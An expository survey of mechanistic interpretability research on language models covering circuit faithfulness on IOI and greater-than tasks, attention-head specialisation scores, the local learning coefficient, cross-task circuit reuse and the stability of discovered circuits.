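The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The full model correctly completes the sentence with "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 points above any other token's. A small denominator cannot explain this error, because the full model clearly favours "Stephen".

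In a harsher version of the test, the corrupted prompt could also mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this fair because the published account of IOI does not involve either. The mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15, so even the average was poor. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because romantic contexts activate components outside it, although the researchers did not identify any. The matched pairs are closer to the conditions in which Wang and colleagues found the circuit, so they give stronger evidence of isolated failures.

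The Greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst matched pairs, its top answer was always an acceptable year. It is the most dependable of the three circuits for predicting what the model will do across the task. But it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests and could lose half its edges, so its list of edges is a poor guide to which connections the model needs.

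## Measuring what a single attention head specialises in

A list of a circuit's members does not explain what each of them does. Researchers fill this gap with labels such as "induction head" and "name mover", which imply that the head has specialised. Specialisation can mean three things, each of which needs its own test:

- Pattern: the head attends or writes in a recognisable way, such as always attending to the previous token.
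- Selectivity: the head is tuned to one kind of input, such as computer code.
- Selective damage: ablating the head harms one ability much more than others.

The tests give different results for one head in a small model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained for *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6) has the same attention pattern as head 1.7, so both are induction heads. The two are about equally sensitive to small weight changes on general text, but on code, changes to 1.6 raise the loss (prediction error) more than changes to 1.7 do. As the model learned induction, removing 1.7 became clearly more harmful, but the change for 1.6 was less distinct from the changes for heads with other functions, so a researcher who relied on ablation alone might have overlooked 1.6.

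### Scores for known functions

Some scores describe where a head attends on test inputs. Others use the head's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended to a given token.

| Head type | A head scores high if | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | It attends to the token just before | What it copies from there |
| Induction | On repeated random tokens, it attends to the token after the earlier occurrence | Whether it also copies that token |
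| Successor | Its weights turn an item such as "Monday" into the next one | When it attends to such items |
| Copy suppression | Its weights match a predicted token to its earlier occurrence and lower its logit | How strongly it acts on real text |
| Name mover | Its weights raise the logit of the name it attends to | Which name it attends to |

The two attention scores are simple averages. If a sequence of *P* random tokens appears twice, and *A* is the attention weight, they are

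$$\text{previous-token} = \text{mean}_t\, A_{t,\,t-1}, \qquad \text{induction} = \text{mean}_{t>P}\, A_{t,\,t-P+1}$$

With *P* = 50, the token at position 60 first occurred at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. A score of 0.8 means the head places an average of 80% of its attention on the right position.

To compute the successor score, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, pass a token through the embedding, the first MLP block, the head's value and output matrices and the unembedding. The head is correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. The score is the share of tokens on which the head is correct, across eight kinds of sequence that include numbers, months and letters. Heads that score above one half count as successor heads, and Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

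*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates copy suppression with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Early layers of the model predict another "love". A copy-suppression head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to the token, it is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. In a corresponding test of the head's attention, the query for a predicted token matches that token's own key best in 95.7% of cases.

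Wang and colleagues tested the weights of the name movers in the IOI circuit, but their test measures only copying, and copying alone does not solve the task. The name movers would score just as high without the S-inhibition heads, which direct their attention to the right name.

### What a threshold can show

A head that passes a threshold can perform the function under the conditions of the test. The threshold is a convention, and heads just above and below it may hardly differ. Heads with the same label may differ a great deal. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues labelled heads by ablating each one, collecting the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and finding the pattern that explained the largest share of them. They gave three heads the label for matching brackets and similar pairs. The pattern explained 98% of the affected predictions for head 1.5, 43% for head 1.3 and 23% for head 0.7,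 although manual inspection suggested that the automatic classification had missed many cases for head 0.7.

Counts of specialised heads depend on how many heads a study examines. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that 18.8% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 16.9% of those in Pythia-410M belong to a known functional class, and concludes that this share stays constant as models grow. However, the study classified only the 30 highest-ranked heads in the smaller model and the 80 highest-ranked in the larger one, about 21% of the heads in each, so the share could not have exceeded 21%. The remaining heads may have functions that nobody has looked for.

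### Heads with several roles

A high score is also weak evidence that the function is the head's main one. Gould and colleagues examined head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, which has the model's highest successor score. They took 128 random passages from the training data, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and looked at the predictions that got worse. Succession accounted for only 38.2% of the head's total benefit. Completing acronyms, predicting later items in a sequence and copying earlier tokens made up about a third, and 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. The label "successor head" is accurate but incomplete, and a further experiment found that the head is necessary for continuing numbered lists.

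The opposite can happen too, when several labels describe one function. Earlier studies had called heads such as 10.7 "negative name movers" on IOI and "anti-induction heads" in work on repeated text. McDougall and colleagues explain both as copy suppression. To test this on ordinary web text, they removed everything from the output of 10.7 except its suppression of attended tokens, and kept even that only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. They then compared the change in the model's output distribution with the change from ablating the head's direct effect:

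$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{only copy suppression kept})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{head ablated})} = 76.9\%$$

This supports a label much more strongly than a high score on a test designed for that label, because it measures how much of the head's effect on a broad range of text the label explains. The explanation is still incomplete, since McDougall and colleagues cannot predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

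Ablating other heads can also change what a copy-suppression head appears to do. When researchers ablate the name movers, head 10.7 has less copying to suppress, so it lowers the correct name's logit less. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair on IOI, and neither has to take over the name movers' function to do so.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have to guess a function before they can test for it with any of these scores, but they can compute the local learning coefficient (LLC) without such a guess. The LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights, and its refined version does this for one head or one kind of data.

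The loss can be pictured as a landscape whose height depends on the weights, with the trained model near the bottom of a valley. Some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Others leave it the same, because a weight is unused or because another weight can compensate. Let vol(*t*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than *t* above the minimum. The LLC describes how quickly that volume shrinks as *t* halves:

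$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

If the loss is *w*², the values of *w* whose loss is within *t* of the minimum run from −√*t* to √*t*. Halving *t* divides the width of this range by √2, so λ is 1/2. Other simple losses give different values of λ.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | *t*^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | *t*^(1/4) | 1/4 |
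| *u*² + *v*² | *t* | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | *t*^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| Does not depend on *w* | A constant | 0 |

If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the two weights count as one. A higher λ means the weights must be set more exactly to keep the loss low, so researchers treat the LLC as a measure of complexity.

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a model with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, they take many small steps that follow the slope of the loss downhill but include random noise. Ideally, this produces settings with probability *p*(*w*), and the estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by a constant:

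$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here ℓₙ is the loss on *n* samples, *nβ* controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and *γ* controls how strongly it stays near *w*\*. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues set *nβ* to 30 and *γ* to 200. If the loss rose by 0.5 on average, the estimate would be 30 × 0.5 = 15.

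The LLC can be refined to one head by varying only that head's weights. It can also be refined to one kind of data, such as code, by measuring the loss on that data alone. The two restrictions can be combined.

The theory assumes that *w*\* is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and the true value for a transformer is unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the values themselves. A high value also does not identify a head's function, because it could come from a complicated algorithm or from a large store of memorised phrases.

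### How heads separated during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues calculated each head's refined LLC throughout the training of a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. The curves were similar at first and then diverged. Heads of the same type, as judged by attention patterns and ablation, tended to have curves of the same shape.

Most heads were "multigram" heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps, such as "prevent … from". In layer 1, the multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs, and the induction heads had lower ones. Automatic clustering of the curves cleanly separated the two induction heads from the rest of layer 1. The separation was less clean in layer 0, where one multigram head was at first grouped with the previous-token heads.

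The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because standard measures of cluster quality did not work with only eight curves per layer. Better evidence comes from three more training runs with different random seeds, in which the original clusters still mostly matched the head types. The final LLCs alone add less, because ablating each head by substituting its activations from another input ranked the heads in nearly the same order and took less compute. The new information comes from the shape of the curves and the comparison between kinds of data.

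In that comparison, head 1.6's LLC on code rose well above that of 1.7, which led the researchers to predict that 1.6 specialises in repetitions common in code. When they ablated each head and looked at the worst-affected predictions, those for 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters. This supports their hypothesis, although the evidence comes from selected examples.

### From the LLC to a multigram circuit

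The refined LLC also led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about. They trained a one-layer model, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the target for calculating the LLC of each head in the two-layer model. Partway through training, this value began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while it rose for heads in layer 1. The researchers suspected that the layer-0 heads were shifting from handling simple multigrams to supporting more complex predictions in layer 1.

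Head 0.7 fits this account. After 8,500 training steps, ablating it made the model worse at completing words such as "transactions". By the end of training, at about 50,000 steps, ablating it mainly made the model worse at closing brackets. Its attention was too diffuse to suggest this function, whereas head 1.5 clearly attends to the opening bracket.

To test the connection, the researchers used path patching. They ablated the layer-0 multigram heads but passed the change only to head 1.5. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where the LLC had suggested a change of role. By the end of training, the effect on brackets without nesting was small. The experiment supports a circuit in which layer-0 heads help head 1.5 close nested brackets. Because the researchers ablated the layer-0 heads together, the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of head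 0.7.

### Tests in larger models

Researchers have since used the LLC on much larger models, but mostly without separating heads. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies it to whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A related method measures susceptibilities, which describe how a component responds when one continuation of a text becomes slightly more common in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to sort tokens in Pythia-14M into 510 interpretable clusters, half of which match features from sparse autoencoders.

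Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the most direct check on single components in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify a 26-component circuit for closing brackets in Pythia-1B, then measured the loss landscape around all 144 of the model's components. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) agreed moderately with ranking them by the effect of ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

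Across 154 checkpoints, Ji and colleagues found that changes in the average curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in that component's ablation effect. The correlation was almost the same (0.50) when they instead used the typical ablation effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all components share. A count of the directions in which the data constrain a component was more specific to that component, but changes in this count barely correlated (0.09) with changes in the ablation effects of the circuit's own components.

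Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling procedure moved weights in Pythia-1B by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Estimates made this way may therefore describe a region far from the trained model. Ji and colleagues did not test the two-layer model, so their finding does not directly overturn the results there, but it makes it risky to assume the same method works on larger models.

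### Why similar heads divide the work

Heads in the same layer have the same architecture and start with random weights, so nothing assigns them different functions in advance. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in attention-only models with small starting weights, all layers first learn from the same simple statistics of the text, such as which tokens follow each other.

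*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) explains how heads can then separate, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a list of noisy vectors, and the task is to pick out the one that also contains a signal. Each head scores the vectors by how well they match a direction it has learned, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

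Suppose that the signal has one part that is always the same and another whose sign flips between inputs. All heads first align with the constant part, because it is useful on every input. Two identical heads would receive identical updates and never separate. Random starting weights, however, leave a small difference *d* in how two heads align with the flipping part. Early on, this difference grows at a rate proportional to its size:

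$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}\tau} = c\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d(\tau) = d_0\,e^{c\tau}$$

For vectors with 10,000 dimensions, *d*₀ is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and growing from there to 1 takes ln(100)/*c*, or about 4.6/*c*. This is why the heads appear identical for a while and then split quickly. One head learns to detect the positive version of the signal and the other the negative version. If the signal varies in several directions, the heads split along the strongest first and the weaker ones later.

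The resulting heads may not have simple functions. With three directions and eight heads, ordinary softmax attention produced heads that each responded to a different combination of signs across all three directions. When Sagitova and colleagues normalised attention across all the heads together, each head tended to learn a single direction. Whether a head's function can be described simply may therefore depend partly on the architecture. The analysis covers only one layer and a stylised task.

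The best solution also doesn't always determine which head does what. In a three-head model from *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), the best solution fixes only the sum of the heads' contributions to each feature. If the sum has to be 0.6, one head could supply all of it, or each head could supply 0.2.

The training data can also influence how heads divide a task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Both heads first learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers between them, and the LLC of the whole model fell, which suggests that the division was a simpler solution. This happened even without weight decay, a training penalty that favours small weights.

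When the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists was 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads divided the numbers at first, but one head's share kept shrinking. Eventually that head switched to copy suppression, and the other copied every number. At similar average gaps, a small spread in gap size left one head almost inactive, a larger spread produced copy suppression, and a still larger spread led the heads to divide the numbers.

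The copy-suppression head had a clear pattern in its weights, but ablating it did not affect the model's accuracy. The ablation slightly increased the loss and made the predictions less confident. McDougall and colleagues had linked copy suppression in GPT-2 small to reducing overconfidence, so heads with similar patterns can affect a model's confidence in opposite ways.

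## Whether a circuit is specific to its task

Induction heads have a clear function but serve many tasks. To test whether a whole circuit is specific to one task, Li and Subramani measure its consistency across examples of that task and, separately, whether its units matter more for that task than for others.

A circuit can reuse the same components without being specific to its task, or be specific without reusing them. Head 10 in layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the circuits of all six tasks studied, but it attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, so we learn little about any one task from its presence. In contrast, a hypothetical model could add numbers with many neurons, each responding only to sums that end in a particular digit. Removing all of these neurons would harm addition and little else, yet two problems whose sums end in different digits would use none of the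 same neurons.

### Measuring reuse and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, *Cᵢ*. The task's circuit, *S_P*, contains every unit that appears in at least a fraction *P* of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

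$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, e}. With *P* at 50%, the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 78%.

For specificity, let Δ be the drop in accuracy on task *A*, measured on 200 new examples, when the researchers ablate the circuit of task *B*. The specificity gap compares the damage from *A*'s own circuit with the average damage from the circuits of the other tasks in the set *T*:

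$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 40 on average, the gap is 20 points. Each comparison is within a single task, so it does not matter that some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. The table also includes necessity relative to matched random controls.

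| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean gap, zero ablation | Mean gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their task. The average RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points. The gaps in the other three models are close to zero.

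Neuron circuits show the reverse pattern, and differences in size do not explain it. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors has about 6,900. Ablating the small ARC Challenge circuit still lowers accuracy on ARC Challenge by more than half, while ablating another task's circuit lowers it by less than a third on average.

The low reuse of neurons depends partly on how many the method selects. The top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked neurons for arithmetic recur across symbols, code and word problems, while lower-ranked ones are increasingly tied to one format. Selecting many lower-ranked neurons would therefore reduce the measured reuse, even if the highest-ranked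 ones were shared. But Li and Subramani found much lower reuse for neurons than for components at every circuit size they tried, from 1% to 30%.

On IOI, ablating the neurons that recur across examples leaves accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the 256 recurring features had no effect. Ablating each example's own top features, however, made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example. The second ablation also removed several times as many features, which may account for some of the damage. Across all six tasks, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent.

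### The role of shared MLP blocks

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of the heads attends to the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

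The circuits are so large that much of this overlap is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B's addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Llama-3.2-3B's includes all 28, so ablating it would probably disable the model on almost any task. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to its minimum, the gap between them is zero however else they differ. A properly matched control is also impossible for the Llama circuit, because no MLP blocks remain outside it. When the addition circuit contained only 1% of components, it was specific in most models.

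Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts unique to each task, using only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a unique part generally harmed other tasks about as much as its own. But ablating the part unique to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components are specific to their task.

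Which components are in a circuit depends more on the attribution method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks have an overlap of 0.56 when both come from EAP-IG and about 0.38 when both come from RelP. Each method tends to select certain kinds of component. In the Gemma models, for example, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, while RelP circuits include many more heads. Some of the overlap between tasks is therefore due to the method.

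### Reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used EAP-IG, 500 examples per task and a stricter threshold of 95%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Reuse then stayed between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main training phase.

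This suggests that circuits become less uniform across examples as training proceeds, but the evidence is weak. For most of the main phase, the model's accuracy on addition, CopyColors and both ARC sets was near chance. The method selects the top 10% of components whether or not the model can do the task, so many of these circuits may not describe a working mechanism.

The decline was also uneven. In a final phase on curated data, accuracy on CopyColors rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse recovered to about 30% on that task but fell to 7% on IOI. Necessity is hard to measure in this model because it has only 272 components and loses substantial accuracy when researchers ablate a handful at random.

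### Attention heads that two tasks share

Earlier studies treated shared components as a discovery about the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. Path patching identified 32 important heads across the two circuits, 25 of which (78%) belonged to both.

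The two circuits also work similarly, with early heads that detect a repeated word and mover heads that copy a token to the output. The main difference is that Colored Objects relies on another group of heads, rather than the inhibition heads, to direct the movers towards the object in the question.

Li and Subramani object that such overlap cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Their objection applies less to Merullo and colleagues than to studies that report only overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the greater-than circuit, so its heads are not needed for every task.

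They also tested the shared mechanism directly. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the movers attended less to those colours, as the account of IOI predicts. Forcing one negative mover to attend to the wrong colours as well raised accuracy to 93.7%. The researchers had to supply the wrong answers, so this is evidence of how the heads interact, not a practical way to improve the model. They also patched only heads, which leaves out the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's shared components.

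### Combining circuits

If circuits contain reusable parts, combining two of them might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small encoder-decoder transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps some individual activations and replaces the rest with averages. They then formed the union of two masks. The table shows the accuracy of the "repeat" circuit, which turns ABC into ABCABC, the "reverse" circuit and their union. Another operation, "echo", turns ABC into ABCC.

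| Circuit | Copy | Repeat | Reverse | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Union of both | 80% | 69% | 10% | 78% |

The union can echo, although neither circuit can do so alone. But it can barely reverse, even though it contains the whole reverse circuit, possibly because activations outside the union are set to their averages from the repeat task and no longer have the values the reverse circuit worked with. A circuit's behaviour depends on the activations around it as well as on its members, so circuits are less like interchangeable modules than the echo result alone suggests. The model also had only 58 million parameters and learned these operations, and combinations of them, during training.

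The overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether one can do the other's task. The reverse and swap circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.42, among the highest in the study, yet the reverse circuit gets only 1% of swap problems right. Hanna and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where one circuit names a country from its capital and another names a category from a member, as in "diamonds, and other". Their components overlap by 0.58. On capitals, the category circuit recovers 0.61 of the capital circuit's own performance, but on categories the capital circuit recovers only 0.2. The category circuit is much larger, and a symmetric index cannot show that one circuit can do more than the other.

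### General machinery or units that are too coarse

The overlap may arise because models reuse general components, such as heads that retrieve and copy information. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is good evidence of this for a few heads. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75, across 13 models, between the overlap of a model's circuits for written-out and numeric arithmetic and its accuracy on arithmetic in English. Sharing may help a model generalise, but better models could also have both more overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

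The other explanation is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse a unit. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and, because of superposition, can represent more features than it has neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same computation. When Li and Subramani divided the blocks into neurons, overlap between tasks almost disappeared, except between the two ARC sets.

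Edges also separate tasks better than components do. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, every pair of tasks overlapped by at least 0.25 on components but often by only 0.05 to 0.15 on edges. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used EAP-IG to find edge circuits in five models. Circuits for calculating expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" overlapped relatively strongly whether the prompt used symbols or words, but overlapped much less with circuits for spelling out the same expressions without calculating. Circuits for parsing sentences and for parsing arithmetic expressions could not do each other's task. Kisako and colleagues caution that a few shared edges may account for much of the effect, so low overlap does not prove that circuits are independent.

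A third possibility is that the prompts mix skills. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Path* that text chosen to show induction may also require arithmetic, so the resulting circuit will include paths for both. They therefore keep only paths that appear for the original prompt and disappear for two altered prompts, one without the target skill and one containing only the last token. Even after filtering, the paths for complex skills contained those for simpler ones, so some sharing seems to be real.

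The explanations are compatible. Reuse seems to explain the mover heads better, while coarseness seems to better explain much of the overlap in MLP blocks. Some heads are also less general than others. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a class of heads that produce the same output for differently worded prompts of one task. On average, two prompting styles for the same task share 73% of these heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones.

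### Editing one behaviour without harming others

If two behaviours depend on the same general-purpose components, changing those components will affect both, however precisely researchers locate them. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on one pattern of logical inference at a time and measured how its accuracy on other patterns changed. Accuracy changed more on patterns whose circuits overlapped more with the circuit for the edited pattern. Lei and colleagues call this a law, but the evidence is a correlation, and their measure also counts improvements as interference. Training the model to separate the circuits before editing it reduced the side effects. Researchers can also leave the shared components alone and change the signals that direct them, as Merullo and colleagues did when they redirected the inhibition heads.

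If whole blocks are too coarse a unit, editing neurons or features should be safer. But the neurons that recur across a task's examples make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so editing them could miss much of the behaviour. The edit could also harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the two ARC sets by 26–31% on average.

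## Stability of circuits across samples and analysis settings

Researchers usually search for a circuit once, with one set of prompts and one choice of settings. Méloux and colleagues treat the result as a statistical estimate that should come with a measure of how much it would vary if someone repeated the search.

For an edge *e*, most methods try to estimate the average effect of giving it corrupted information. If *M*(*x*; *e* ← *x*′) is the measure of success on prompt *x* when *e* carries its value from the corrupted prompt *x*′, the true average and its estimate from *n* prompt pairs are

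$$\theta_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[M(x) - M(x;\, e \leftarrow x')\big], \qquad \hat\theta_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M(x_i) - M(x_i;\, e \leftarrow x'_i)\big]$$

Drawing a new sample of prompts changes only the estimate, while changing the measure of success or the way prompts are corrupted also changes the true value being estimated.

### Small differences near the cut-off

Suppose a search keeps the four highest-scoring edges. The table gives invented scores from two samples of prompts for the same task.

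| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, kept | 0.88, kept |
| B | 0.60, kept | 0.62, kept |
| C | 0.32, kept | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30, kept | 0.28 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.31, kept |
| F | 0.28 | 0.30, kept |

No score changes by more than 0.03, but the circuits share only A and B, so their Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33.

How often this happens depends on how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation of σ, their average over *n* prompts has a standard error of σ/√*n*. If σ for edge D is 0.30, equal to the edge's mean score, then 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.03, three times the gap between D and E. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 900 prompts. Edge A stays in the circuit in either case. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that, as expected, circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number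 of examples grew.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that even the exact effect of an edge varied markedly between prompts for the same task, so some instability would remain even with a perfect scoring method. EAP's scores had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects, but varied more relative to their means.

### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

The main experiment used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and a simple form of subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways:

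- Bootstrap: draw 100 resamples from the original dataset with replacement. If each resample is as large as the original, some prompts occur several times and about 37% are missing.
- New prompts: generate fresh datasets for the same task.
- Paraphrase: reword the prompts. They did not do this for agreement.

The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits. The error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

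| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new prompts | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
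| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 44% | 30% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. The averages for resampling and rewording the prompts are not directly comparable, though at face value they suggest that rewording matters much less.

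The two sets of results cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have both results, the bootstrap average is 0.43, so the gap is wider than it looks. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge.

The gap between the bootstrap and new prompts is harder to explain. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size, so the two should give similar results. But on IOI, Llama's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new prompts. Resampling alone is unlikely to quadruple the error, so the underlying prompts probably differed too. The original IOI dataset came from Hanna and colleagues, and the generator came from Wang and colleagues. On greater-than, the errors were similar, so a difference in dataset size may be a better explanation there. A bootstrap also drops more than a third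 of the examples, whereas paraphrasing keeps them all.

Many of these circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so we can conclude less from their instability. The search started with 30 edges and added more only until they connected the input to the output, with no target for faithfulness. But circuits that did fairly well were also unstable. On the greater-than task, the bootstrap circuits agreed with the two Llama models on 79% of prompts but overlapped by only 0.42 and 0.33.

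### Changes of method and setting

Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They varied the version of EAP, the type of ablation and the method of combining scores across prompts, then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

On greater-than, the lowest overlap was 0.09, between a circuit with 10 edges and the median circuit with 28, which shared three edges. The difference in size explains only part of this, since the overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.07, or one shared edge out of 14. Circuits for the agreement task were more stable, with no overlap below 0.53. Six of the seven greater-than circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, so circuits with few edges in common matched the model about equally well.

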